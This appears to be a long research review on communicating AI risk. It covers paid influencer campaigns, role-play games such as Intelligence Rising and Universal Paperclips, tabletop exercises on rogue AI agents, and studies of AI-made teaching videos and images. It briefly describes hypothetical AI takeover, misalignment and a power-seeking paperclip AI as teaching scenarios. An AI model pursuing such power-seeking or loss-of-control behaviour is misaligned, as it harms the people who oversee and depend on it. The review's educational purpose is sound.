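There is no good count of how often sponsored AI risk videos name their sponsor. Green has been open about his arrangement with ControlAI. In September 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu, the firm would not say who was paying and had already written the script, including how frightened she should look. She turned down the offer, and said that most such deals, on both sides of the debate, are never disclosed. This is one person's account, and nobody has traced the money behind the offer.

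Huxiu also reports that the Future of Life Institute put $8 million into advertising in key American states, including adverts in which a mother described her child's suicide. A page recruiting creators for a campaign called Protect What's Human asked for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. Viewers may trust such people because they don't look like lobbyists, which makes it more important to disclose in the videos who paid for them.

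Build American AI, a non-profit connected to a political fund supported by technology investors and executives, also offered creators $5,000 a video for optimistic messages about AI. Huxiu says it has more than $140 million of political money behind it. Most of that presumably goes to elections rather than creators, so it isn't directly comparable to the Future of Life Institute's $100,000 a month.

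IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports the findings of a *WIRED* investigation into the campaign. Lifestyle influencers first praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity. The organisers later asked them to warn about China and suggested scripts to deliver while cooking or looking after children. Creators marked some of the posts as adverts but did not always make clear who had funded them.

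A larger investigation appeared in November 2026. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Some articles defended selling chips to China and others attacked "AI doomers". The evidence of payment is that the links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks. Most posts did not mention a sponsor, but one disclosed that it was an advert and named Build American AI.

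The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend was involved, but much weaker evidence of who hired it. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* reports that there is no conclusive link to Nvidia, which stood to gain from the posts, and that the influencers who supported the chip sales have 14 million followers. That figure measures how many people could have seen the posts, not how many did, so it is not comparable with AI in Context's view counts.

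Model Republic is a publication of the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for AI safety. The Midas Project also pays for its own videos. In *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, the journalist Leighton Woodhouse discloses to readers that the Midas Project employs him to make these videos, and he links to his first one.

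## Do games and interactive films teach people about AI risk?

Games and interactive films may teach people things about AI risk that a talk or video doesn't, but there is very little evidence that they do. The people who run the best-known game about an AI race have published their impressions of it but no test results. Researchers have tried a few other games about AI with families and students, but they did not test whether players understood the risk of extinction or loss of control.

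### Learning from your own bad decisions

Role-play can show people how competition pushes companies to release AI systems before they are safe. A player who runs one of the companies has to decide whether to slow down while a rival catches up. If the game ends in disaster, players can look back at their own decisions and see why each one seemed reasonable at the time. People who hear about this pressure in a lecture may accept that it exists and still assume that they would have behaved better.

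Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, add that the future of AI depends on many organisations reacting to each other, which is too complicated for one person to think through. They cite research in which people tried to predict how real conflicts would turn out. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in each side's position, while groups that acted out the conflict were much more accurate.

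That research was about predicting conflicts, so it doesn't show that role-play helps people understand AI. Other studies that Avin and colleagues cite suggest that people interpret the same information differently depending on their role, so someone who spends an afternoon playing the head of an AI company might come away with more sympathy for the company and no clearer idea of the danger.

### A session of Intelligence Rising

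Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, designed by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, eight players work in pairs. Two lead the American government and two lead the Chinese government, while the others run the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. A game usually has four to eight turns, each standing for one or two years, and a turn goes roughly like this:

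1. The facilitator describes how the world has changed.
2. Players negotiate with each other, for example over a treaty or a shared research project.
3. Each team chooses some actions to take in public and others to take in secret, such as spying on a rival.
4. Teams divide their limited supply of AI "talent" between researching new technologies and developing products. They roll one die for each unit of talent to see whether the work succeeds, and early technologies unlock more advanced ones.
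5. The facilitator decides what the other actions led to.

The players and facilitator of one online game published accounts of it. The American team began by negotiating a treaty. The United States would stop Alphabet from researching dangerous capabilities, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would share safety research. But companies that no player controlled had not signed it, and they carried on.

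Meanwhile, China had developed such strong cyberattack capabilities that it seemed close to winning. The Americans agreed to let Alphabet break the treaty to work on cyber weapons, but Alphabet used the opportunity to pursue human-level AI instead. Its player reasoned that if anyone was going to build it, it should be Alphabet, which had the most talent and had done the most safety research.

China attacked Alphabet's headquarters to stop the project. Alphabet's last attempt to finish its AI failed on a dice roll, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. China ended up dominating the world and spent years checking its own advanced AI. A roll of a ten-sided die then determined that the AI was safe.

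One of the American players was unnerved by how easily they had given up on cooperation. They had about two minutes to try to stop Alphabet, and spent them in frustration instead. A lecture on arms races probably would not have affected them the same way.

However, the rules made this outcome more likely. Either one side won or everyone lost, and the same player wanted a version in which all sides could win together. Alphabet's player did the research openly partly because they had not understood how secret actions worked. If they had understood, China might not have found out in time to attack. Players can easily mistake the effects of a game's rules, or of luck, for lessons about the real world.

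The game also covered only part of the argument for existential risk. Players vividly experienced how competition leads people to take chances with AI, but they learned much less about how training could give a system the wrong goals, because a die roll decided whether the AI was safe. Someone could finish the game understanding the race well and still think that a dangerous AI is one that has come to hate people.

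A good debrief could fill some of these gaps. When the game ends, the facilitator reveals anything hidden, and players discuss what surprised them and how well they met their goals. They also record any disagreement with the facilitator's decisions. Avin and colleagues consider the debrief crucial for helping players absorb what they have learned and for challenging the facilitator's biases.

### What the facilitators observed

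*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that technology companies in the games usually end up racing each other. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the researchers also found that these companies stress safety when talking to governments but often give it a low priority internally. In the games, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

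These are facilitators' impressions of what players did, and they don't measure what players learned. They are also weak evidence about how a real race would go, because facilitators decide the results of many actions and their own beliefs about AI affect the story. The game's design also encourages racing. Avin and colleagues made talent scarce because they wanted to explore competition, and they say the resulting tension pushes players towards more creative solutions.

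Little has been published about how players react. Avin and colleagues say that most participants in the early games wanted to play again and many wanted to read more about the subject. These responses indicate interest rather than understanding. An evaluation of participants was still forthcoming when Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) released an earlier version of their paper.

Beginners may get the least out of the game. Many players know roughly what an American president does, but far fewer know what the head of an AI laboratory does. Avin and colleagues found that the game was more useful to people who already knew something about AI, and that the number of options could become overwhelming as technologies accumulated.

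A full game takes four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts at a much shorter version had not worked, and that people who play online tend to lose interest or answer emails. If each of the 43 games had ten players and lasted five hours, people would have spent 2,150 hours playing, compared with about 1.4 million hours watching AI in Context's *AI 2027* video. The game therefore makes more sense as training for a few influential people than as a way to inform the public. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the project began, says the aim was to let decision-makers test their assumptions, although one of the game's five versions is an educational board game.

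### Other games about AI takeover

The same Cambridge centre also made a game that anyone could play at home, an add-on for *Civilization*, a popular computer game in which players build an empire. MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat* explains that players can invest in AI research and succeed by creating an AI smarter than humans. Meanwhile, the risk of a rogue AI grows, and only safety research reduces it. Shahar Avin, who worked on both games, acknowledged to the magazine that this one could feed people's fears, but said players also see the tools they have for reducing the risk.

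The add-on could teach players that safety research competes with other priorities. But its designers decided in advance that AI would become dangerous and that safety research would help, so players who pick up these ideas are learning the designers' opinions, without necessarily getting the reasons a lecturer would have to give.

*Universal Paperclips*, a browser game from 2017, comes closer to explaining misalignment. The player acts as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and eventually turns the whole universe into them. Playing this role can show people why a system with a harmless goal and no malice might seek ever more money and computing power. But many players may miss this and simply enjoy watching the numbers go up.

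The organisation behind the *AI 2027* scenario also runs a tabletop exercise based on it, which other groups have adapted. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation in Warsaw for influential people in animal advocacy. The players took the roles of governments, AI companies, meat producers and others over four rounds and three hours. The organisers were testing whether the movement's strategies would survive rapid progress in AI, rather than testing the players. At Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, 30 students and staff played a similar three-hour game in December 2024, with roles including an activist and an investigative journalist.

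Government officials play such games too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises on loss of control by the research organisation RAND, in which participants acted as the president's national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse scenario in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries dealt with criminals exploiting a government-backed AI model.

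*Rehearsing the Future* argues that these exercises give participants a kind of "muscle memory" for making decisions under uncertainty. This might be true of officials who rehearse a crisis every few months, but someone who plays once gets very little practice. None of the accounts of these takeover games reports a test of what players understood before and after playing.

### AI Odyssey

*AI Odyssey*, a board game for families, does have such a test. It teaches AI literacy, including how developers train an AI system and what ethical problems it can cause. Players collect data cards to improve their own AI while investigating a rumour that someone at their company is developing an unethical one.

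Ding and Holland (2025), in *AI Odyssey*, tried their game on nine people in three families, whom they found through friends and relatives. All nine answered the same ten multiple-choice questions before and after playing. Together they gave 65 correct answers out of 90 beforehand and 67 afterwards. Two people gained two points each, two people lost a point, and the other five had the same score both times. (Ding and Holland give the average gain as 0.19 points, apparently by averaging the three families. The average per person is 0.22.)

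The two people who improved were a father and son in the only family that played twice, and Ding and Holland think the second game explains their improvement. But the daughter also played twice, and her score did not change. With nine people and no control group, two extra correct answers could easily be luck.

All four people who answered the ethics question correctly before playing got it wrong afterwards, while two others went from wrong to right. The four may have been guessing or found the question confusing, since the game seems unlikely to have taught them something false about ethics.

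The way the game presents ethics may also be a problem. Players learn that AI needs data because they can't advance without collecting it, whereas they read about ethical problems on cards. An 11-year-old struggled to read phrases such as "adversarial attacks" and asked her father to read the card aloud. Half an hour into one session, another father still wasn't sure when he could draw a card. People who are still working out the rules have less attention for the content.

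*AI Odyssey* has a "rogue AI", but it has little to do with misalignment. The rogue AI belongs to whichever player has the second-largest number of data sets when another player's AI reaches the top level. The other players then join forces to destroy its data. In the story, an unethical developer causes the trouble, so a child could reasonably conclude that AI is safe as long as good people make it. The ten questions did not cover this.

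*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) used a more informative test to study a party game about generative AI. Thirty people played online in groups of three, and researchers graded their understanding before and after. An accurate answer scored 1, no clear understanding scored 0, and a mistaken belief scored −1. For AI risk, this scoring would distinguish someone who thinks AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious from someone who has no idea how it could be dangerous. A test that marked both answers as wrong would miss any progress from one to the other.

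### A town council debates surveillance

Adam and Lauradoux (2022), in *Un jeu à débattre pour sensibiliser à l'Intelligence Artificielle*, describe a French game about whether a town should use AI to control an epidemic. Players join a town council in one of five groups, such as older residents, shopkeepers or technology enthusiasts. A company offers the council three systems:

- cameras with facial recognition that fine people for breaking health rules
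- an app that uses people's online activity and location data to recommend uncrowded places
- a health pass that gives healthier people more points to spend on entering public places

Each group divides five points between the three, and then the groups try to change each other's minds. Adam and Lauradoux ran six sessions for a total of 103 secondary school pupils in October 2021, and later one for about 80 engineering students. In one of the school sessions, the votes changed like this:

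| Round | Cameras | App | Health pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 13 |

After the first round, the older residents persuaded others that the health pass was unfair to people their age. Then the people from outside the town centre warned that the app could manipulate its users. In the last round, two groups that hated the cameras realised they could stop the cameras from winning by moving their points from the app to the health pass.

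The health pass therefore won although nobody had come to like it more. Those pupils had learned something about tactical voting, but the change in votes is little evidence of what they had learned about AI.

Adam and Lauradoux did not test the players' knowledge, but their observations are useful to teachers. Pupils generally assumed that the systems would never make mistakes, and they worried least about the app, perhaps because they already gave so much personal information to social media. Some of the engineering students complained that none of the three options was any good, which was the point the designers wanted to make. Adam and Lauradoux say that players need a well-run discussion after playing and debating to absorb the lesson.

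The game is about surveillance, privacy and discrimination, not extinction. But it takes under two hours and teachers can download the materials for free, so a similar game could suit lessons on AI takeover. Pupils could, for example, debate whether a company should release a system that passed its safety tests but behaved oddly in one of them.

### An interactive film

*AI Basics: Thrills or Chills?* is a two-hour workshop built around four interactive films of about ten minutes each. Percy explains in *AI Basics* that audience members answer questions and discuss each film, and that their views become part of the session. Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, funded the original project.

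At the beginning and end, people choose whether AI is as important as the internet, the Industrial Revolution or the evolution of humans. By Martin Percy's own figures, the share choosing human evolution rose from about 10% to about 40% on average. The share choosing the internet fell from about 20% to almost none, and the share choosing the Industrial Revolution from about 70% to 60%.

These figures come from the film's maker, who acknowledges he is not impartial. He doesn't say how many people answered, and there was no comparison group. At one session in Cambridge, beginners sat next to leading experts on AI risk. Percy says this led to wonderful discussions, but the beginners may have changed their answers to match the experts'.

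The question also measures people's opinions about importance rather than what they know, because someone who expects AI to cure every disease could choose human evolution as readily as someone who expects it to kill everyone.

Percy does have some evidence that the subject makes a difference. In a similar workshop he made about climate change, people usually kept their opinions, though they often held them more passionately afterwards. He infers that many people have not yet made up their minds about AI. If he is right, an interactive film could influence them quite easily, but other things they watch later could too.

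His earlier interactive film on resuscitation had a much stricter test, which checked whether people could still do what the film had taught them. He says that when researchers tested people six months later, those who had trained with the film did 29% better than those who had learned face to face.

### The Atlas of AI Risks

The Atlas of AI Risks is a website that shows the possible uses of an AI technology and the risks and benefits of each. Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) built it at the research laboratory Nokia Bell Labs and tested a version about facial recognition, which shows 138 uses as dots on a map. Visitors first follow a short guided story and can then click on any dot to find out more.

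Bogucka and colleagues used a language model to write most of the content and an image generator to illustrate each use. They checked the results with help from other specialists and replaced 12 of the 138 pictures because of problems such as incorrect cultural details or insensitive depictions of gender roles. AI-generated illustrations can need this much checking, and people also object to them for other reasons.

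The test involved a sample of 140 Americans that matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant first wrote an email asking policymakers to stop some uses of facial recognition and approve others. Half then explored the Atlas, and the other half a dashboard modelled on an existing database of AI incidents. Both groups wrote a second email with the help of their tool.

The Atlas did better on the main measures. Fifty-three percent of its users agreed that it had helped them understand both the risks and the benefits, compared with 32% of dashboard users. That 21-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, with 70 people in each group, so it is probably not due to chance. The Atlas scored 68 out of 100 for usability, and the dashboard scored 50. People also spent longer exploring the Atlas, which Bogucka and colleagues take as a sign of engagement.

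But the Atlas was likely to seem more balanced than the dashboard because it did a better job of presenting benefits and risks side by side. The two tools also differed in so many other ways that we can't tell whether the AI-generated pictures helped.

People's belief that a tool helped them understand something is also weak evidence that it did. The emails could have provided better evidence if Bogucka and colleagues had counted the correct risks and benefits each person named before and after using the tool, but they report ratings and times instead. Twenty participants said the tool didn't help because they already had strong opinions about facial recognition.

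### What a well-tested game looks like

Researchers have done much better tests of games that teach people to spot misinformation. In the online game *Bad News*, the player runs a fake news site and attracts followers with tricks such as impersonation and emotional language. Like Intelligence Rising, it casts players as the people causing the problem, but it takes only about 15 minutes.

In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), Maertens and colleagues ran three experiments, randomly assigning people to play either *Bad News* or *Tetris*. Participants then rated the reliability of headlines, only some of which used the tricks. *Bad News* players rated the misleading headlines as less reliable than *Tetris* players did. When the researchers retested players regularly, the effect lasted for at least three months. Without retests, it was no longer statistically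 significant after two months, so the retests probably worked as reminders. Someone who plays a game about AI once may well forget its lesson just as quickly.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed several experiments on misinformation games and concluded that players had become more suspicious of both true and false headlines, but no better at telling them apart.

A game about AI takeover could have the same effect. After watching a simulated AI destroy the world, players might call any AI system dangerous, and researchers who asked only about dangerous systems would score all their answers as correct. A fair test would also include systems that are unlikely to cause harm, such as a program that sorts holiday photos and has no access to anything else. Players who understood the argument could explain why the photo program worried them less.

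## Do people learn as well from AI-made teaching videos?

People seem to learn about as much from a short AI-made teaching video as from a human-made one, at least when the subject is simple and someone has checked the script. The best evidence comes from experiments on management and English vocabulary that used tools from around 2023. Studies of newer video models mostly report whether people like the videos or how experts rate them, rather than what viewers learn.

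### How people make these videos

Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos*, used AI to remake four short videos from a management course at a Swiss university. They worked in four steps:

1. They asked ChatGPT for a script on a topic from the course.
2. They gave the script and one photo of the human teacher to a program that produced a talking likeness of the teacher with a synthetic voice.
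3. They made background pictures with image generators, using parts of the script as prompts.
4. They checked the material for false statements and put the video together in ordinary editing software.

This usually took three or four hours per video. The human-made originals had taken 16 to 28 hours each.

Mistakes can enter at every step. A script written by ChatGPT can contain false statements or omit important qualifications, and the synthetic voice will read these errors in the same confident tone as everything else. The voice can also mispronounce words. Image generators can produce pictures of the wrong subject. Netland and colleagues wanted pictures for "operations" management and got medical surgery. An editor can also pair a correct sentence with an unrelated picture. Errors in the script are probably the most harmful, because beginners can't spot them, while most people would notice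 a picture that doesn't fit the topic.

It helps to check the script before making the rest of the video. In *From recorded to AI-generated instructional videos* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a customised version of ChatGPT wrote a lecture to accompany a teacher's slides, and two experts checked the text before the researchers generated the voice and presenter.

Newer models can generate whole scenes. In *Comparison of AI-generated and human-made animated videos for medical education*, Kaya, Kıyak and colleagues (2025) used Google's Veo 3 to make a video of less than two minutes about a road accident and the hospital treatment that followed. Veo 3 could generate only eight seconds at a time, so they used the last good frame of each clip to start the next. They had to guard against lines spoken by the wrong character, meaningless sounds in short dialogues, and pictures that lost sharpness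 from clip to clip. The video took about 40 hours of work and about $20 in AI credits.

Language models can also write code that draws diagrams and animations. *Bespoke* (2026) describes a system that works this way because models that generate video directly have trouble with equations, diagrams and step-by-step arguments. The code still needs checking, since *LLM2Manim* (Joshi, Ke and colleagues, 2026) found that labels could overlap and notation tended to become inconsistent. But this approach probably suits an explanation of misalignment better than generated film scenes do, because the argument is a series of steps.

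### Ratings and exam scores in the management experiment

Netland and colleagues tested their videos online with 447 Americans in the summer of 2023. Each person watched four videos of about three minutes each, two AI-made and two human-made. One group saw the AI-made versions for the first and third topics, and the other group saw them for the second and fourth. Participants rated each video on nine questions, such as whether it was engaging, and took a 12-question multiple-choice exam at the end.

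Participants liked the human-made videos slightly better. Ratings for the AI-made videos were 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale after adjusting for differences between participants and topics. Exam scores did not clearly differ, averaging 1.23 out of 3 per topic after an AI-made video and 1.24 after a human-made one.

Across all viewings, how much people liked a video had almost no relation to how well they scored on its exam questions. Ratings and exam scores also didn't match in the results for individual topics. The ratings here are averages of the nine rating questions, and the exam scores are out of 3.

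| Topic | Rating: AI-made | Rating: human-made | Exam: AI-made | Exam: human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a workplace organised (5S) | 4.29 | 4.12 | 1.51 | 1.65 |
| Solving technical problems (TRIZ) | 3.69 | 4.16 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| Delivering parts only when needed | 4.31 | 4.16 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| How much stock to order at once | 3.76 | 4.27 | 1.29 | 0.97 |

People disliked the AI-made video on ordering stock but did better on the exam after watching it. They preferred the AI-made video on organising a workplace but did no better afterwards, and perhaps slightly worse.

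The group that saw AI-made videos on the first and third topics gave higher ratings on all four topics, including the two for which it saw human-made videos. Netland and colleagues interpret the ratings as a mild preference for AI-made videos on two of the topics, but that group may just have been more generous, which would be a simpler explanation.

The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Netland and colleagues recruited the second group two weeks after the first, so assignment to a version was not strictly random. They also excluded more than half of the 955 people who took part, for incomplete answers or failed attention checks. After adjusting for participants' background, the AI-made video's advantage on ordering stock falls from 0.32 to 0.16.

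The exam scores were also low. Someone who guessed every answer would average 0.75 out of 3, and people who watched the AI-made video on delivering parts averaged 0.79. The study had no exam beforehand and no group that skipped the videos, so we can't tell how much anyone learned. The two versions may have seemed equal partly because neither taught people much. The participants were online workers with little reason to care about stock control, and students on the course might have learned more from both versions.

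### Remembering words and using them

Xu and colleagues tested learning more thoroughly, though on a narrower subject. They randomly assigned 76 Chinese university students to watch either a recording of a teacher or an AI-made video presented by a likeness of that teacher. Each video taught eight unfamiliar English words in just under eight minutes.

The researchers measured retention (remembering what the video said) by asking students for the meaning of each word. They measured transfer (using knowledge in a new situation) with 24 questions that asked students to complete sentences or pick words with similar or opposite meanings. Students also rated how demanding the lesson was.

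| Measure | AI-made | Recorded | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention (out of 8) | 7.50 | 6.53 | Yes |
| Transfer (out of 24) | 18.11 | 16.87 | No |
| Mental load (1–5) | 2.40 | 2.78 | No |
| Mental effort (1–5) | 2.19 | 2.49 | No |
| Feeling of a teacher's presence (1–5) | 2.89 | 3.66 | Yes |

Students who watched the AI-made video remembered about one more word. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because its voice had a clearer and more consistent accent and its script flowed better. The study can't separate these explanations because the videos differed in voice and script.

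The paper also claims that the AI-made video reduced mental load, but that difference could be due to chance. The transfer result is uncertain for the same reason. With only 38 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest advantage for either video.

Transfer matters more than retention for teaching people about AI risk, because viewers can memorise a slogan without understanding it. But this transfer test covered only the eight words, so it was much easier than applying an argument to a new case.

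### What experiments with newer tools have measured

People can prefer an AI-made video without learning more from it. Kaya and colleagues showed 210 Turkish medical students a video they had made with Veo 3 and a human-made cartoon with the same script. The medical school had used the cartoon since 2018. About 84% of the students found the AI-made video more engaging, and 79% would rather use it in class. But the study did not test the students' knowledge, and it compared realistic scenes with an old cartoon, so a new film with human actors might have done just as well. The video was also meant to start a discussion of a medical case, not to explain a concept. Patterson, who co-authored another study in which students liked AI-made videos tailored to them, warns that preference is not the same as learning.

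Joshi and colleagues tested how well 100 American students learned one topic from narrated animations and another from PowerPoint slides. A language model had coded the animations, and people had checked them. The students scored 83% after the animations and 78% after the slides. This is good evidence that AI can help a teacher make a useful animation, but it doesn't show that the animations were as good as ones made by a person. Narration and movement may have produced the whole advantage.

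The choice of model may also matter. *SLATE* (2026) reports an experiment in which 30 people studied language lessons from slides made by three AI models, with ten people per model. Average scores rose by 15.6 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.7's slides and by 11.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but fell by 2.7 with the third model's. The groups were very small, and none studied human-made slides. Still, a good result with one recent model may not hold for another.

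*Are Video Models Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners in Education?* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of current video models, but it used expert ratings instead of testing learners. Eighteen specialists rated videos that five models, including Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, made from 215 teaching prompts. The best model, Wan 2.6, scored 0.45 out of 1. That score combines subject knowledge, usefulness for teaching and safety, so it doesn't mean that 45% of the videos were correct.

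The specialists complained of unreadable labels, wrong numbers and units, and steps that went by too quickly to follow. The videos were worse on harder material. Wan 2.6, for example, scored 0.52 on prompts for the youngest pupils and 0.28 on prompts for college students. All the specialists also co-wrote the paper, and the prompts followed the Korean curriculum, so other teachers might score the videos differently. Lee and colleagues say only trials with real learners can show whether high-scoring videos teach people more.

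These results are consistent with the earlier experiments, because Netland and colleagues chose, checked and edited everything their tools produced, while Lee and colleagues judged unedited model output. With careful editing, a weak model may well produce a better lesson than a strong model would without it.

Other recent projects also rely on experts' opinions. *From Content Generation to Learning Support* (2026) reports that 31 of 32 instructors thought AI-made videos would teach better if a quiz and extra help followed. They are probably right, since practice usually helps, but they were predicting what students would learn, not measuring it.

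### AI-made videos without a careful editor

Carelessly made AI videos, often called "slop", are already on the sites where students look for help. In *AI-Generated "Slop" in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*, Jones, Newman and colleagues (2025) define slop as material made mostly or entirely by generative AI "with little or no apparent human care" for whether it is accurate, fluent or helpful. By this definition, even an accurate video can be slop if nobody appears to have checked it.

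Jones and colleagues searched YouTube and TikTok in February and March 2025 for ten topics that medical students find hard, such as how enzymes work. They found 1,082 relevant videos in English. One researcher watched at least 30 seconds of each, or the whole video if it was shorter, and flagged those with signs of AI. Three reviewers then watched the flagged videos in full.

Jones and colleagues classed 57 videos, or 5.3%, as slop. The share was 5.8% on YouTube and 3.7% on TikTok, and most of the YouTube examples were short vertical clips. They think the true share was higher, because their method caught only obvious cases. The share may also have risen since, as the search predated the release of Veo 3.

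The study can't show what proportion of AI-made videos are bad, because the first check would probably have missed carefully made ones. The reviewers also had to find at least two faults in a video before calling it slop, which doesn't quite match a definition that leaves out quality.

The list of faults is more useful than the percentage. Jones and colleagues describe 16 types, including:

- false statements, such as a claim that biochemistry makes the sun rise and set
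- true statements without an important exception or context
- narration errors, such as reading "ETC", short for electron transport chain, as "et cetera"
- diagrams with invented words or impossible structures
- pictures that have nothing to do with the narration
- analogies that fall apart when the viewer thinks about them

One video compared part of a nerve cell to a beehive with a gate, where worker bees let the queen in. Beehives have no such gate, and the queen rarely leaves. An AI-made video on misalignment could make a similar mistake by comparing a misaligned system to a disobedient dog. A disobedient dog knows what its owner wants and does something else, while the system may have learned the wrong aim. A viewer who remembered the comparison could misunderstand the danger because of it.

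Jones and colleagues identified faults that should hurt learning, but they did not test viewers, so they could not measure the harm. The slop videos did not get significantly fewer views per day than the others, though with so few examples the study could easily have missed a difference.

### Pictures that decorate and pictures that explain

An attractive picture can make a lesson worse even if it relates to the general subject. According to the psychologist Richard Mayer's theory of multimedia learning, people take in sounds and images through separate channels, each of which can handle only a limited amount at once. Pictures that show what the narrator is explaining help the two channels work together, while pictures that are interesting but irrelevant to the explanation use up attention the viewer needs to follow it. Researchers call such additions "seductive details" and the advice to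 leave them out the "coherence principle". Jones and colleagues give the example of a video on fatty acids that showed supplement pills on a tray.

Many obvious pictures for a video on AI risk are decorative in this sense. An image generator can produce a robot with red eyes, a glowing brain or a ruined city, but none of these shows how training could give a system the wrong aim. The robot may mislead viewers as well as distract them, since some people already associate AI mainly with robots and many think that consciousness would make AI more dangerous. A viewer who remembers the robot but forgets the narration could come away with the wrong explanation of the risk.

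A better picture would show part of the argument. For example, a video could show the coin-collecting agent described earlier picking up the coin in its usual spot several times, then move the coin and show the agent running past it to the old spot. Without these pictures, the viewer would miss a step of the explanation. A video would probably be better without pictures that only add atmosphere, at least while the narrator is explaining something difficult.

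*PedaCo-Gen* (Baek, 2026) points out that video models often favor visual quality over effective teaching, and *Bespoke* reports that they struggle with diagrams. So the easiest pictures to generate are often the least useful for explaining misalignment. Lee and colleagues found that the models scored an average of 0.55 out of 1 for leaving out distractions, which was better than their scores on most other principles of multimedia learning. But the test used only one prompt, which asked for teaching material. A request for a dramatic video about AI would presumably produce more distractions.

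Some decoration may be justified because people at home may need a striking picture to stop them scrolling past. A campaigner could reasonably open with one and then switch to plain diagrams. The coherence principle is about learning, so campaigners can't use it to predict how many viewers the picture would attract or whether it would make them more worried.

### What carries over to AI risk

None of these experiments used a video about AI risk, and none of the studies of AI risk videos described earlier compared AI-made and human-made versions. Any claim that AI-made videos teach this subject well therefore depends on results from other subjects.

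The findings probably apply to simple facts and definitions about AI risk. People who can learn the meaning of an English word from a synthetic presenter can probably learn the meaning of "misalignment" from one, provided that someone who knows the subject has checked the script. Given the gap between ratings and exam scores, campaigners should also be cautious, because viewers who call an AI-made video engaging may not have learned anything from it.

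It is much less clear whether the results apply to the whole argument for existential risk. Netland and colleagues chose topics on which specialists largely agree, and they suggest that subjects like philosophy and politics may be harder to teach this way. Xu and colleagues doubt that their result holds even for science and engineering, where a script must explain a chain of reasoning. *The Reel Deal* (2025), which found short AI-written videos effective, also warns against extending its findings to other subjects without new tests.

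A video on AI risk has to explain why training might go wrong and make clear which steps in the argument experts dispute. Jones and colleagues found that AI-made biology videos often oversimplified or left out exceptions, even on standard textbook subjects. An editor of a video on AI risk would have to watch for the same faults without an agreed textbook to check against. Viewers may also react differently to a synthetic presenter that warns them about AI than to one that teaches vocabulary.

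The main experiments tested people in the same session as the video, so they don't show what anyone remembered a week later. A fair test for AI risk would use the same checked script for a human-made and an AI-made video, so that only the production differed. A third version with an unchecked script would show how much learning depends on an editor's checks.

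## Do AI-generated images make science less believable?

AI-generated pictures and videos can make science less believable, mainly when viewers notice something odd or learn that AI was involved. The effects are mostly small, and some experiments found no clear effect. None of the experiments used material about AI risk, so we don't know whether viewers would be harsher on a channel that warns about AI and also uses it.

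### The picture and the label

An AI-generated picture could reduce trust because it looks wrong or because people react badly to a disclosure label, a notice that the picture is AI-generated. Many studies compare a real photo with a labelled AI image, which can't separate these two effects.

In an invented example, researchers show four groups of people the same article about a vaccine and ask how credible it is, from 0 to 100. Only the picture and the label differ, and the average ratings are:

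| | No label | Label saying "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Real photo | 70 | 62 |
| AI image | 68 | 60 |

The AI image lowers credibility by 2 points and the label lowers it by 8. Researchers who compared only the unlabelled photo with the labelled AI image would have found a 10-point drop and might have blamed the image, although the label caused most of it. Researchers who compared only AI images with and without a label would have measured the effect of the label correctly, but not the effect of the image.

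A study therefore has to vary both the image and its label. This can be awkward because one of the four groups sees a real photo falsely labelled as AI-generated, and the researchers have to correct the label afterwards.

### News photos and posts about gene editing

An experiment on news images used a similar design. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photo or a matching AI image. Some photos carried a credit, and some AI images carried a label. On average, the version people saw made little difference to whether they wanted the outlet's newsletter.

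People's beliefs about the picture seemed to matter more. Many could not remember afterwards where it had come from, and many thought that even the real photo was AI-made. Demand for the newsletter and the outlet's perceived quality were both about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed the picture was AI-made, even when the photo was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but the study randomly assigned the pictures, not people's beliefs about them. People who already distrust the news may be more likely both to suspect that a photo is AI-made and to turn down a newsletter.

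Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, found a clearer negative effect in an online experiment with 1,171 people. AI-generated news images reduced trust in the news organisation compared with real photos, regardless of how the newsroom disclosed its use of AI. The images also made people less willing to accept AI in journalism. If every AI image came with a disclosure, as this description suggests, the drop in trust combines the effects of the image and the disclosure. The disclosures may also have made the use of AI hard to miss, which could explain why the effect was clearer than in the British experiment.

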